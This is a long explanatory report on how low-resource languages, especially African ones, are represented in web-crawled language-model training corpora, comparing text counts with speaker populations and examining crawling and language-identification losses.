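# Low-resource languages in web-crawled training corpora: text counts, speaker populations and model quality

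## How web corpora are built and how languages are counted

A low-resource language is one with little usable digital text or labelled data, however many people speak it. The term comes from natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, and applies to most of the world's languages. The shortage matters more now because language models learn languages from text, most of which comes from the public web. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) reports that English was the main language of 40.6% of pages, and Arabic of 0.65%, in a mid-2026 crawl by Common Crawl, a free public archive of billions of web pages. English therefore had about sixty times as many pages as Arabic, though it has only four to five times as many speakers as Standard Arabic (about 1.5 billion compared with 335 million).

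The amount of text and data available in a language can be far out of proportion to its number of speakers. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) compares two unnamed official languages, which Joshi and colleagues' slides for the talk identify as Dutch and Somali. Dutch had 29 million native speakers and 2 million Wikipedia articles, while Somali had 18 million native speakers and 5,500 articles. Two large catalogues of language datasets held 69 items for Dutch and 2 for Somali.

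### Pretraining and the corpus behind it

Pretraining is the first stage in making a language model. The builders assemble a large body of text, called the pretraining corpus, and split it into tokens, the units a model processes, each usually a word or part of a word. Given a stretch of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the correct token would have received a slightly higher probability. It repeats this step billions of times. Raw text matters so much because this process doesn't require anyone to label it.

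In *Goldfish*, Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2024) trained small models in 350 languages on measured amounts of text and prompted the English models with "Goldfish are". A model trained on 5 megabytes, about a million tokens, repeated itself ("a few years of the most of the most"). A somewhat larger model trained on 1 gigabyte produced a grammatical but false sentence that placed goldfish, which are freshwater fish, in the sea.

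Most open pretraining corpora start from Common Crawl and go through much the same steps. Kudugunta, Caswell and colleagues (2023), in *MADLAD-400*, describe theirs in detail:

1. They took every Common Crawl snapshot up to 20 August 2022, deleted lines that recurred across documents, and threw out pages without at least three lines of 200 characters or more.
2. They ran language identification, the automatic labelling of text with the language it is in. Their classifier, trained on about 500 languages, labelled each sentence, and each document took the label that most of its sentences got. (Such labels are often wrong for small languages.)
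3. They counted "questionable" sentences: those whose label disagreed with the document's, those under 20 or over 500 characters, those heavy with digits and brackets, and a few other kinds. A document went out if more than 20% of its sentences were questionable, or if it had fewer than five sentences.
4. Two of the authors looked at 20 documents in each of 498 languages, most of which they did not speak, and dropped 79 languages.

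That left 419 languages, 87 of them African, and 2.8 trillion of the initial 5 trillion tokens. The median language has 1.2 million tokens, roughly the amount used to train the English model that kept repeating itself.

Other builders make different choices, and a single choice can determine whether a corpus includes a language. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a web corpus whose builders started with 252.6 billion Common Crawl documents and kept only those containing English. *FineWeb2* (2025) started with the documents that an earlier English project had discarded, about 60% of all documents, and searched them for every other language.

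Removing duplicates also changes the totals. Web pages are often crawled repeatedly and copied from site to site. Olmo 3's three-stage clean-up cut 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. For Somali, *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) pools three existing collections into 1.37 million documents, about 588 million tokens. Its first pass removed only exact copies, ignoring differences in capitalization and spacing, yet it eliminated 17% of the documents from the largest source, compared with 0.16% of those from Wikipedia. Two published totals for the same language can therefore differ considerably just because one team removed copies more strictly.

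### What "low-resource" measures

Joshi and colleagues devised the field's best-known scale of language resources, which sorts about 2,500 languages into six classes. They classified each language by its number of labelled datasets in two catalogues and its number of Wikipedia pages, which they used as a proxy for unlabelled text. Each dataset counted as one, regardless of its size.

| Class | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
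|---|---|---|---|
| 0, "Left-Behinds" | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1, "Scraping-Bys" | Cherokee, Bhojpuri | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2, "Hopefuls" | Zulu, Maltese | 19 | 300 million |
| 3, "Rising Stars" | Indonesian, Afrikaans | 28 | 1.1 billion |
| 4, "Underdogs" | Russian, Dutch | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5, "Winners" | English, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

Neither axis measures how many people speak a language. The clearest example is Class 1, which includes both Cherokee, with around 2,000 speakers, and Bhojpuri, with 53 million in northern India and Nepal. Calling both low-resource describes how much data catalogues and Wikipedia hold for them, which can change. *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) prefers the term "low-resourced" because a language can leave that state when somebody collects text.

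Researchers have used the label "low-resource" very loosely. Hämäläinen (2021), in *Endangered Languages are not Low-Resourced!*, objected that it had come to cover almost anything other than English, and later counts support him. Massoud and Ahmadi (2026), in *ABAQUS*, searched the titles and abstracts of about 80,000 papers in the field's main archive and found the label applied to 1,073 languages, with between a few hundred and over a billion speakers each. Nigatu and colleagues (2024), in *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, closely examined how 150 papers used the label. The most common criterion was a lack of data, usually labelled data, but the papers also cited a language's political and economic standing, a shortage of experts or devices, a lack of basic software, and how much say speakers had in what got built. Two languages in the same Joshi class can differ on all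 of these criteria.

Massoud and Ahmadi score each of 8,168 languages from 0 to 100, combining its presence in corpora, models and benchmarks with the supply of grammars, dictionaries and translated sentence pairs. Nearly three-quarters of the languages score below 10. Scores correlate only moderately with speaker population (rank correlation 0.456); Basque and Welsh, for instance, score far higher than their speaker populations would predict. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (2026) finds a similar pattern in the number of models available in a language. On its fitted line, a language with ten times as many speakers has only about twice as many models. The languages with the most models for their number of speakers are overwhelmingly European.

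The ABAQUS score records whether a language appears in a corpus but not how much of it is there, so a few hundred pages count the same as a few billion. Measuring the amount requires going back to the corpora, and the first difficulty is deciding what to count.

### Tokens, characters and bytes

Websites and pages are the least precise units for measuring a language's share of the web. For July 2026, *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* reports that English accounted for 49.6% of websites in one survey and 40.6% of pages in Common Crawl. Neither figure shows how much text is in English, because a page may hold one line or a whole novel. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark paper, warns that Common Crawl probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts, such as Tigrinya and Khmer.

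Corpus builders mostly report tokens, characters or bytes. A character is a single letter, sign, space or punctuation mark. A byte is a unit of storage, and UTF-8, the encoding that nearly all web text uses, spends between one and four bytes on each character. Plain Latin letters take one. Letters in other scripts take two or more. The opening sentence of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights shows what follows from this (the counts include spaces and punctuation):

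| Language | Sentence | Characters | UTF-8 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | All human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights. | 63 | 63 |
| Swahili | Watu wote wamezaliwa huru, hadhi na haki zao ni sawa. | 53 | 53 |
| Amharic | የሰው ልጅ ሁሉ ሲወለድ ነጻና በክብርና በመብትም እኩልነት ያለው ነው። | 44 | 114 |

The Amharic text is the shortest of the three in characters and by far the longest in bytes. Amharic script writes a consonant and its vowel as one sign, so it needs fewer signs, but each sign takes three bytes. In a corpus with equal content in all three languages, Amharic would have the smallest share by character count and the largest by byte count.

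A language's token count depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, as well as on the text itself. Some tokenizers treat every byte as a token, so the byte counts in the last column of the table are also their token counts. Most use a vocabulary learned from sample text, with whole words for the languages that made up most of the sample and only fragments for the rest, so the same Amharic sentence has a different number of tokens in each model.

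The usual correction is the byte premium, which Arnett, Chang and Bergen (2024), in *A Bit of a Problem*, define as the ratio of the bytes that two languages need for the same content. With English as the reference:

byte premium = bytes in the language ÷ bytes in English, for matched text

The byte premium is the product of two factors, bytes per character and number of characters, each relative to English. For the Amharic sentence, these are 2.59 and 0.70, which gives 1.81. One sentence is a poor sample. Arnett and colleagues used up to 100,000 translated segments per language pair and got 1.72 for Amharic, 1.18 for Hausa, 1.42 for Somali and 5.10 for Burmese. They got 1.07 for Swahili, although the Swahili sentence above is shorter than the English. Premiums computed from only 100 lines per language pair still correlated at 0.955 with those from the full data.

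Dividing a dataset's size by its language's premium gives the size of an English dataset with about the same content. Georgian has a premium of 4.34, so a gigabyte of Georgian holds about as much content as 230 megabytes of English. Chang and colleagues sized all the Goldfish training sets this way. Khmer has a premium of 3.91, so a Khmer dataset must take up 3.91 gigabytes on disk to count as one gigabyte.

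Arnett and colleagues tested whether raw or corrected shares of training text better predicted ten multilingual models' benchmark scores across 22 languages. The corrected shares fitted better, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). The reason to correct sizes is to measure content accurately, since equal uncorrected sizes represent unequal amounts of content. Character counts can distort comparisons in the opposite direction. Characters per speaker, the number of characters a corpus holds in a language divided by the number of its speakers, understates the amount of Amharic content per speaker by about 30% if the sentence above is typical.

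### How many speakers?

Speaker counts are less reliable than the text counts they are compared with. For example, Ethnologue, the standard catalogue of living languages, counted about 4 million first-language speakers of Swahili in 2026 and 91 million second-language speakers, for a total of 95 million. Dividing the amount of Swahili text in a corpus by the number of first-language speakers gives more than twenty times as much text per speaker as dividing it by the total. Joshi and colleagues used a count of 18 million speakers, while published estimates of the total range from about 40 million to 200 million.

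van Esch, Lucassen and colleagues (2022), in *Writing System and Speaker Metadata for 2,800+ Language Varieties*, explain how such figures come about. They gathered census reports, grammars and Wikipedia articles, added up national counts where a language crosses borders, and removed double counting by hand. They then rounded everything, on the grounds that nobody can know that a language has exactly 5,429,310 speakers. They counted first-language speakers only. Censuses rarely track second languages and proficiency varies widely, and in their view technology ought to work for people in their first language anyway. Even that count is awkward where children grow up with two languages at once. Nor could they find out how many speakers read and write a language, arguably the more relevant number for a supply of text.

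Counts also depend on where one language ends and another begins. Akan, in Ghana, has its own language code, but so do Fante and Twi, which it includes, so a database can list one language or two. *LinguaMeta* (Ritchie, van Esch and colleagues, 2024) found that one source listed 3.3 million speakers for the Bikol languages of the Philippines as a group, while the figures for the individual languages added up to almost 6 million. A language's text and speakers can also be recorded under different codes. Massoud and Ahmadi's data lists Malay with roughly 250 million speakers but a score of only 24, because researchers label most of the text from that family of dialects as Indonesian. Dividing the score by the number of speakers would make Malay look badly neglected, when the gap is largely a result of labelling.

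Old speaker data is a smaller but common problem. *Location Not Found* (2026) bases its Hindi speaker estimate on India's 2011 census, adjusted to 2024. *M-GATE* uses Ethnologue's 27th edition, although the 29th was current, to keep its language groupings reproducible.

From here on, speaker figures include both first- and second-language speakers and come from Ethnologue's 2026 edition where it gives them; any figure on another basis is labeled. This report uses totals because people who use Swahili at school or in a government office might type it into a chatbot, whatever they spoke at home. A Tanzanian who speaks Sukuma at home and Swahili at work is counted under both languages, so the totals for all languages add up to more than the world's population. Including second-language speakers changes some counts far more than others. It raises Yoruba from 48 million to 53 million, Hausa from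 58 million to 94 million, and English from 372 million to 1.49 billion. English's share of the web therefore looks less out of proportion to its number of speakers than it would with first-language counts.

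## Text counts set against speaker populations

### How much text MADLAD-400 has in each language

MADLAD-400 covers almost as many African languages (87) as European ones (89), but it has very little text in most of the African ones. Kudugunta and colleagues count the documents, sentences and characters in every language before and after cleaning, which cut the corpus from 33.3 trillion characters to 18.3 trillion. English makes up 9 trillion of the remaining characters, just under half, and Russian, Spanish, French and German make up another 4.9 trillion. The other 414 languages make up the last quarter, and the median language has 8.5 million characters, or roughly fifteen novels.

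African languages other than Arabic total about 13 billion characters, or 0.07% of the corpus. Arabic has another 43.2 billion, but the count doesn't separate African from Asian text. Afrikaans, with 4.8 billion, and Swahili, with 2.4 billion, make up more than half of the 13 billion. Icelandic, the language of a country with fewer than 400,000 people, has 6.4 billion, more than Swahili, Hausa, Amharic, Zulu, Igbo, Yoruba, Oromo and Wolof combined. Latin has more than Hausa, Amharic and Zulu combined. Wolof, the main language of Senegal, has 4.5 million characters, fewer than the 7.8 million labeled as Klingon, a language invented for *Star Trek*.

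These comparisons use characters because Kudugunta and colleagues report token counts only as totals and medians. Dividing 18.3 trillion characters by 2.8 trillion tokens gives an average of 6.5 characters per token, but English and a few other European languages dominate that average, so it is a poor guide to the number of Yoruba tokens. The sentence counts are unreliable. Russian is listed with 823 million documents and exactly 823 million sentences before cleaning, then 12.4 billion sentences after it, which is impossible. The sentence counts for Swahili and dozens of other languages have the same fault, but the character counts for the languages compared here do not.

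A later paper, *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025), provides a rough check on the character counts. The team trained hundreds of models on MADLAD-400, using a tokenizer with a 64,000-entry vocabulary. They report that Hindi, Hebrew and Swahili each have less than 0.3% as many tokens as English. By characters, the figures are 0.22%, 0.34% and 0.03%. *ATLAS* also lists how often its multilingual models sampled each language in training. For the smaller languages, these rates should be roughly proportional to the amount of text, because the team capped the number of times any text could repeat. Swahili's rate is 12 times Yoruba's, compared with 10 times by characters, and Wolof's is 1.9% of Yoruba's by both measures.

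### Characters per speaker

Yoruba has 239 million characters after cleaning and 53 million speakers:

239,000,000 ÷ 53,000,000 = 4.5 characters per speaker

That is about one short word for each person who speaks Yoruba. Faroese has 314.9 million characters, and the Faroe Islands had about 55,000 inhabitants in early 2024:

314,900,000 ÷ 55,000 = 5,725 characters per speaker

That is two or three printed pages each. The table below repeats the calculation for nine more languages. The speaker counts come from three kinds of source:

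- English, Swahili, Hausa and Yoruba have Ethnologue's 2026 totals.
- Amharic, Oromo and Zulu have census counts of first-language speakers, from Ethiopia in 2007 and South Africa in 2011. These are too low, since they leave out second-language speakers and later population growth, so the true number of characters per speaker is lower than the table's.
- Faroese, Kalaallisut (Greenlandic), Maltese and Luxembourgish have the whole population of the home territory in early 2024. This includes residents who don't speak the language and misses speakers abroad.

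| Language | Clean characters | Speakers | Characters per speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9 trillion | 1.49 billion | 6,040 |
| Faroese | 314.9 million | 55,000 | 5,725 |
| Kalaallisut | 279.1 million | 57,000 | 4,900 |
| Maltese | 1.3 billion | 560,000 | 2,320 |
| Luxembourgish | 575.5 million | 670,000 | 860 |
| Swahili | 2.4 billion | 95 million | 25 |
| Amharic | 509 million | over 21.6 million | under 24 |
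| Zulu | 257.4 million | over 11.6 million | under 23 |
| Hausa | 630.2 million | 94 million | 6.7 |
| Yoruba | 239 million | 53 million | 4.5 |
| Oromo | 88.5 million | over 24.9 million | under 3.6 |

Faroese has almost as much text per speaker as English and nearly 1,300 times as much as Yoruba. The difference between Faroese and Yoruba is almost entirely because Faroese has far fewer speakers, since it has only a third more text in total.

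Errors in the speaker counts can't explain a gap this large. Many Faroese speakers live in Denmark, for instance, but Faroese would need about 70 million speakers for its text per speaker to fall to Yoruba's level. Igbo and Wolof have no firm speaker counts, but each has millions of speakers. Igbo, with 251.4 million characters, would match Faroese only if it had about 44,000 speakers, and Wolof only if it had fewer than 800.

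Only Swahili's position depends heavily on whether second-language speakers are counted. With first-language speakers alone, it has 600 characters per speaker, not far below Luxembourgish. English also rises, to about 24,000, so its lead over Swahili shrinks from about 240-fold to 40-fold. The figures for Hausa and Yoruba barely change, reaching 11 and 5. Correcting for Amharic's compact script raises its upper bound only from about 24 characters per speaker to about 34.

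Cleaning matters much more. It cut the text labelled Luxembourgish from 58.4 billion characters to a hundredth of that, but removed less than half of the text labelled Yoruba. Luxembourgish had about 11,000 times as much text per speaker as Yoruba before cleaning and about 190 times as much after. Such a ratio from a lightly filtered corpus may mostly reflect how much junk was labelled as the smaller language.

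Large gaps also appear outside Africa. Bhojpuri has 13.4 million characters of text for 53 million speakers, or about one character for every four people. Cherokee, which Joshi and colleagues put in the same resource class, has about 1 million characters for roughly 2,000 speakers, or about 500 characters per speaker.

### The representation ratio

Characters per speaker grows with the size of the corpus, so it is a poor way to compare a large corpus with a small one. The representation ratio avoids this by using shares. Chung, Constant and colleagues (2023), in *UNIMAX*, define it as a language's share of the training text divided by its native speakers' share of the world's population:

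R = (t ÷ T) ÷ (s ÷ w)

Here t is the amount of text in the language, T the amount in all languages together, s the number of native speakers and w the world population. A ratio of 1 means that the language gets text in proportion to its speakers. For Yoruba in MADLAD-400, with Ethnologue's 48 million first-language speakers and a world population of about 8.3 billion:

- share of text: 239 million ÷ 18.3 trillion = 0.0013%
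- share of people: 48 million ÷ 8.3 billion = 0.58%
- representation ratio: 0.0013 ÷ 0.58 = 0.0023

So Yoruba has about 1/440 of its proportional share. English, by the same calculation, has 11 times its share.

Chung and colleagues calculated the ratio of training text to native speakers for the languages used to train mT5, an earlier multilingual model from Google, taking speaker counts from Wikipedia. Among these languages, the most under-represented had a seventh of its proportional share of text, and the most over-represented had more than 900 times its share. The five languages with the lowest ratios were Chinese, Punjabi, Yoruba, Bengali and Hindi, all with at least 50 million native speakers. European languages had significantly higher ratios than the rest (p < 0.00001). The ratios for Esperanto and Latin were too high to fit on the chart because these languages have almost no native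 speakers. Odia, which has 33 million native speakers in India, had a ratio of zero because it was not in mT5's training data.

No language in mT5's training got less than a seventh of its share, while Yoruba has 1/440 of its share in MADLAD-400. The figures differ because Chung and colleagues measured the text mT5 was trained on, rather than the text in the corpus. mT5's builders raised each language's share of the text to the power of 0.3 and rescaled the results to add up to 100%, which brings large and small languages much closer together.

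An updated version of mC4, the Common Crawl corpus behind mT5, has about 45,000 times as much English text as Yoruba. Under mT5's mixing rule, a model would be trained on only 24 times as much. The ratios below use first-language speakers for English and Yoruba, and Malta's population for Maltese.

| Language | Ratio by text in the updated mC4 | Ratio after mT5's mixing rule |
|---|---|---|
| English | 10 | 1.3 |
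| Yoruba | about 0.002 | 0.4 |
| Maltese | 2.7 | 80 |

The mixing rule probably causes much of the extreme over-representation in mT5. Maltese has somewhat more than its share of this web text, and the rule multiplies that by thirty. Yoruba still has less than its share even after a very large boost, which adds no new text because it only repeats the same pages. The left-hand column is the right one for measuring the supply of text.

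### Other corpora

Comparing MADLAD-400 with the updated mC4 helps show how much these figures depend on one team's processing. Both use Common Crawl pages up to August 2022, so most of the difference between them should come from how each team labelled and filtered the pages. The updated mC4 has 4.1 billion characters of Swahili, 1.7 times as many as MADLAD-400, and 5.2 billion of Maltese, four times as many. It has about 0.3 billion of Yoruba. That is roughly 9,000 characters per speaker for English, 9,300 for Maltese, 43 for Swahili and 6 for Yoruba. Maltese is therefore ahead of English, which it trailed in MADLAD-400, and its lead over Yoruba grows from about 500-fold to about 1,600-fold. Individual figures are uncertain by a factor of several, but the gap between Maltese and Yoruba is at least several hundred-fold in both datasets. The updated mC4 does not include Oromo or Wolof.

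The training data of particular models could be even more uneven. Chang and colleagues compared Norwegian and Quechua in the data for XGLM, a multilingual model from Meta. Norwegian had 71 gigabytes and Quechua 0.01 gigabytes, although Quechua has more native speakers (7.3 million compared with 5.4 million, by Ethnologue's 2024 figures). That is about 13,000 bytes per native speaker of Norwegian and 1.4 per native speaker of Quechua. BLOOM, an open model from 2022, had 0.07 megabytes of Akan in a training set of 1.61 terabytes. Akan has 8.1 million native speakers, so the training set had one byte of Akan for every 116 of them.

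A small count in one corpus can mean that little text exists or that its builders didn't search thoroughly. MADLAD-400's web text includes 24.8 million characters under the Akan code, about 350 times as much as BLOOM's builders used. Chang and colleagues assembled the Goldfish training sets from existing collections, many of which gathered text for particular languages. For 106 languages, they had more text than FineWeb2, even though they stopped at one gigabyte per language.

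Two 2026 publications report the combined share of African languages in several text collections. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) counts Wikipedia articles and FineWeb2 documents. Data Science for Social Impact, a University of Pretoria lab that is building models for 40 African languages, gives the African-language share of Common Crawl pages in its post *AfirkaLLM Part 1* (2026).

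| Collection | Unit | Share in African languages |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, June 2025 | articles | under 5% |
| FineWeb2 (English excluded) | documents | under 0.5% |
| MADLAD-400 (Arabic excluded) | characters | 0.07% |
| Common Crawl, as reported in October 2026 | pages | 0.057% |

Differences in definitions probably explain most of the spread in the table. Azime and colleagues count the Arabic dialects of Africa as African languages. Egyptian Arabic ranks first on their Wikipedia list and Moroccan Arabic ranks first on their FineWeb2 list, with Afrikaans second on both. FineWeb2 also excludes English, which raises every other language's share. On Wikipedia, the 53 African languages together have at most about as many articles as German, which has 4.6% of the total.

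The true share must be somewhat higher than Common Crawl's 0.057%, because the archive's labelling software recognizes only 28 African languages and gives pages in any other the wrong label or none. The share in MADLAD-400, whose classifier covered far more African languages, is almost the same, which suggests that the undercount is small.

### What is in a purely African collection

The Pretoria lab has also pooled most of the open text it could find in African languages. Its sources include FineWeb2, MADLAD-400, Wikipedia and HPLT, another large multilingual web collection. The lab started with about 26.6 million documents and removed roughly 9 million that were too short and 1 million exact duplicates, leaving 16.5 million documents, or 18.6 billion tokens, in 256 languages.

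The total of 18.6 billion tokens may be too high because it may count some pages more than once. Several of these sources took their pages from Common Crawl and cleaned them differently, so two copies of a page can differ by a line or a space, and a search for exact duplicates will miss them. Even if the total is correct, it is less than 1% of the trillions of tokens that developers use to train a general-purpose model.

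The pool has a smaller version of the imbalance between English and all other languages. Afrikaans and Swahili make up about half of the text, and five languages make up two-thirds. More than two-thirds of the languages in the pool (173) have fewer than a million tokens each and together account for 0.1% of the text. Eighty-six have fewer than 10,000 tokens each, less text than one or two long magazine articles.

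Swahili has 18.8% of the pool, about 3.5 billion tokens, or 37 per speaker. An average over all 256 African languages would therefore make the smaller ones look far better supplied than they are. Progress in Swahili also shouldn't be taken as progress in Sango or Luganda.

### What predicts a language's share

If the number of speakers doesn't determine how much text a language has, something else must. Dunn and Adams (2020), in *Mapping Languages and Demographics with Georeferenced Corpora*, tested two candidates, income and internet access, by country. They took 16.65 billion words from Common Crawl pages of 2014 to 2017 and used web addresses to place each page, so that a site ending in .ca counted as Canadian. Then they compared each country's share of the words with its share of the world's people. Some of the regional totals are far apart:

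| Region | Share of people | Share of words |
|---|---|---|
| South Asia | 23.3% | 2.7% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa (without southern Africa) | 10.1% | 2.6% |
| North Africa | 3.4% | 0.7% |
| Western Europe | 5.7% | 14.6% |
| Eastern Europe | 2.4% | 27.4% |

Across countries, the correlation between population and the number of words of web text was 0.39. It rose to 0.49 when Dunn and Adams adjusted population for internet access, and fell to 0.28 when they adjusted it for income per head. So for web text, internet access seems to matter more than income, though on Twitter adjusting for income gave the better fit. Even when adjusted for internet access, population accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in web text between countries.

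Part of the remaining mismatch between text and population comes from the method. Dunn and Adams had to leave out .com and other domains not tied to a country, and American sites rarely use .us. North America therefore has 4.8% of the people in their data but only 1.4% of the words, which understates its share of the web. Countries such as Estonia, where most sites use the national domain, are overrepresented, and this probably inflates Eastern Europe's share too. The result for sub-Saharan Africa is harder to attribute to the method, but I would not rely on its exact size.

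Income seems to matter more in studies of language technology as a whole. Damián Blasi, Antonios Anastasopoulos and Graham Neubig found in 2022 that the economic weight of a language's users was a better predictor of the attention it got from researchers than the number of users was. This doesn't contradict the result for web text, because people with an internet connection and a reason to write can make web pages without the money and universities that research requires.

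Many people who write online use a language other than their own. Dunn and Adams found that English made up 30% of their words, even though much of their data came from countries where it is not the usual language. The effect seems to be very large in Africa. Sub-Saharan countries produced 2.6% of the words in the same data, but African languages account for only 0.057% of Common Crawl's pages. The two figures differ in year, unit and method, so the 45-fold difference is only a rough guide, but it is hard to explain unless most web text from the region is in English, French or Portuguese. If so, more internet access alone would add less text in Hausa or Wolof than would be expected from the number of new users.

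The amount of text collected in a language also depends on where the crawler goes. Data Science for Social Impact took part in a campaign in which 85 people from 19 countries collected 700 web addresses in 34 languages to give Common Crawl better starting points. The lab reports that the crawl of late 2025 reached 38 times as many African domains as before and collected 343,000 more African-language pages. Pages in Setswana rose by 279% and pages in Luganda by 160%. There was no comparison crawl without the new addresses, so some of the growth may have other causes. But if even half of it came from the campaign, the new addresses raised Setswana's share in one crawl by more than years of growth in internet use are likely to have done.

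### Text per speaker and total text

A model learns from all the text it gets in a language, regardless of how many people speak it. Faroese and English have almost the same number of characters per speaker, but English has about 28,600 times as much text in total, so a model should handle English much better. Kalaallisut has about a thousand times as much text per speaker as Yoruba, but their totals are close (279.1 million and 239 million characters), so on quantity alone a model should learn them about equally well. Swahili has only about a hundredth as much text per speaker as Maltese but nearly twice as much in total, so on the same basis a model should learn Swahili better.

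The limited evidence on African languages fits this. Azime and colleagues ranked 14 of them by the amount of text in FineWeb2 and by how well GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, performed in each relative to English. The rank correlation was 0.85 for sorting texts by topic and 0.64 for translation. They urge caution because the sample is only 14 languages. Languages with more web text also tend to have more dictionaries, translations and labelled data, so the correlation doesn't prove that the web text caused the better performance.

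Characters per speaker and the representation ratio are therefore measures of fairness, showing how unevenly text is distributed among the people who might use a model. A prediction of how well the model will work in Yoruba should start from the total amount of usable Yoruba text, which is at most 239 million characters.

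## What is lost, mislabelled or unusable on the way into a corpus

MADLAD-400 has only 239 million characters of Yoruba. A count like that can be low because people have put little Yoruba online, because the crawler never visited much of what they did put there, or because the builders' software mislabelled or discarded pages the crawler had collected. The first problem calls for more writing and publishing in Yoruba, the second for a better list of addresses to crawl, and the third for better software. Software also often labels pages as Yoruba when they aren't, which makes the count too high.

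### Text that nobody put online

In most countries south of the Sahara, secondary schools, universities, courts and ministries work mainly in English, French or Portuguese, a legacy of colonial rule. Someone who speaks Wolof all day may have learned to write only in French, and publishers have little reason to print Wolof books for people who are used to reading French. Much of the use of African languages is also spoken, in conversation, radio, sermons and voice messages, and becomes text only if somebody transcribes it.

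Some, but not all, of the differences in text per speaker between languages match differences in schooling and official use. Tanzania teaches primary school in Swahili and Ethiopia's federal government works in Amharic, and both languages seem to have several times as much text per speaker as Hausa or Yoruba. But Oromo has less text per speaker than any of these four, even though primary schools in Ethiopia's Oromia region have taught in it since the early 1990s.

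Ajayi, Umwari and colleagues (2025), in *Language Diversity*, compared what people write in three African languages on Reddit with what local news outlets publish. They collected all the posts they could get from five years of the forums r/yoruba, r/Rwanda and r/amharic, and articles from BBC Yoruba, the Rwanda Broadcasting Agency and Ethiopia's Fana Broadcasting Corporation. They then used Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model from Meta, to identify the main language of each text.

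| | Yoruba | Kinyarwanda | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 629 | 994 | 465 |
| Posts mainly in the language | 8.4% | 2.0% | 15.7% |
| Posts mainly in English | 90.5% | 97.6% | 84.3% |
| News articles | 62 | 105 | 86 |
| Articles mainly in the language | 100% | 100% | 100% |

By these labels, about 150 posts from five years of Reddit were mainly in one of the three languages. That count may be too high, because only 3.4% of the Amharic posts had at least as many Ethiopic letters as Latin ones. Some of the 15.7% labelled as mainly Amharic must therefore be mislabelled or in Amharic spelled with Latin letters.

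The contrast depends a lot on the choice of sites. Many users of r/yoruba are asking for translations from English, and r/Rwanda is a forum about the country, where users aren't expected to write in Kinyarwanda. Ajayi and colleagues picked the news outlets because they publish in the local language, so a score of 100% was almost certain. They conclude that news is a better source of training text than conversation sites. News is certainly purer, but 253 articles can't show that it is plentiful, and a model trained only on news would get few examples of how people talk to each other.

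They also observed that when BBC Yoruba or Fana posted on Facebook in the local language, many readers replied in it. So people do write Yoruba and Amharic casually when somebody else starts. But Facebook disallows crawling and Common Crawl follows such rules, so these comments don't reach corpora built from Common Crawl.

### Pages the crawler never reached

Common Crawl finds new pages by following links from pages it already has. Even a good Luganda news site can therefore stay out of the archive for years if no English or French site links to it.

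The main evidence on how much this matters comes from the campaign that gave Common Crawl 700 new starting addresses. Data Science for Social Impact reports that the late-2025 crawl then collected 28.75 million pages from 15,561 domains. A full crawl has billions of pages, so these figures presumably cover only African sites. Pages in Sango, the main language of the Central African Republic, rose by 259%, nearly as much as pages in Setswana. The lab gives figures only for Sango, Setswana and Luganda, as examples of languages that "leapt", so the typical language probably gained less.

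If the 28.75 million pages come from African sites, the 343,000 additional pages in African languages equal only about 1.2% of them. Most of what the crawler found on those sites must be in English, French, Arabic or Portuguese, or have no usable label. Better crawling therefore runs into the first problem fairly quickly, because the owners of the sites it reaches often write in English.

The lab then ran its own filter, AfriCC, on the enlarged crawl. From a shortlist of 892,000 pages, it kept 109,062, about one in eight. For each page kept, two separate language identifiers had assigned the same African language. These pages make up only about 1% of the lab's resulting collection of 10.2 million documents, but a few hundred extra pages could easily double the supply in one of the smaller languages.

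### Why language identification fails on rare languages

A language identifier compares the letter sequences or words in a text with patterns learned from labelled samples, and outputs the most likely language. Its recall for a language is the share of pages in that language that it labels correctly. Its precision is the share of pages it assigns to that language that are actually in it. For rare languages, identifiers usually have very high recall but very low precision.

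Take 10 million web pages, of which 1 in 100,000 is in the language a builder wants. That is not an extreme case. Only 57 pages in every 100,000 in Common Crawl are in any African language, so the 28 languages that the archive recognizes average about two each. Suppose the tool has a recall of 95% and puts the wanted label on 0.1% of all other pages:

- 100 pages are in the language, and the tool finds 95 of them.
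- 9,999,900 pages are not, and the tool gives the label to about 10,000 of them.
- Of the 10,095 pages with the label, 95 are in the language, or 0.94%.

For a language that makes up 1 page in 100, the same tool returns 95,000 correct pages and 9,900 wrong ones, a precision of 91%. Precision is higher only because the language is more common. For half of the pages labelled as the rare language to be correct, the tool could mislabel no more than about 1 in 105,000 other pages.

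Real tools fall far short of that. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) measured how often three identifiers gave an African language's label to text in another language. The average rate was 0.02% for GlotLID, 0.08% for FUN-LangID and 0.7% for AfroLID, which specializes in African languages. At these rates, with recall still at 95%, precision in the example above would be 4.5%, 1.2% and 0.14%, respectively.

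Language-identification errors cluster on text that hardly belongs to any language, such as lists of names, product codes and page footers, which is common on the web. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues list some of GlotLID's errors. It labelled a line of English football tags as Banjar, an Indonesian language, a page about text-message birthday greetings in Uzbek as Hausa, and a French line about Calvin Klein as Northern Sotho (Sepedi), a South African language. If even a tiny fraction of French shopping pages are mislabelled this way, they outnumber the real Northern Sotho pages.

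For most of the languages covered by the broadest language identifiers, the only labelled text is religious, usually a Bible translation. An identifier trained only on scripture in a language is poor at recognising a football report or a phone advertisement in it. GlotLID also tends to favour religious text when it sorts web pages, so it finds more of the kind of text it was trained on and misses other kinds.

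AfroLID has a different weakness. It can't label text as English. The posts on r/Rwanda are largely in English, but AfroLID labelled 62.7% of them as Kinyarwanda and others as languages such as Swahili and Wolof. GlotLID, which can label text as English, labelled 2.3% of the posts as Kinyarwanda, close to Llama's 2.0%.

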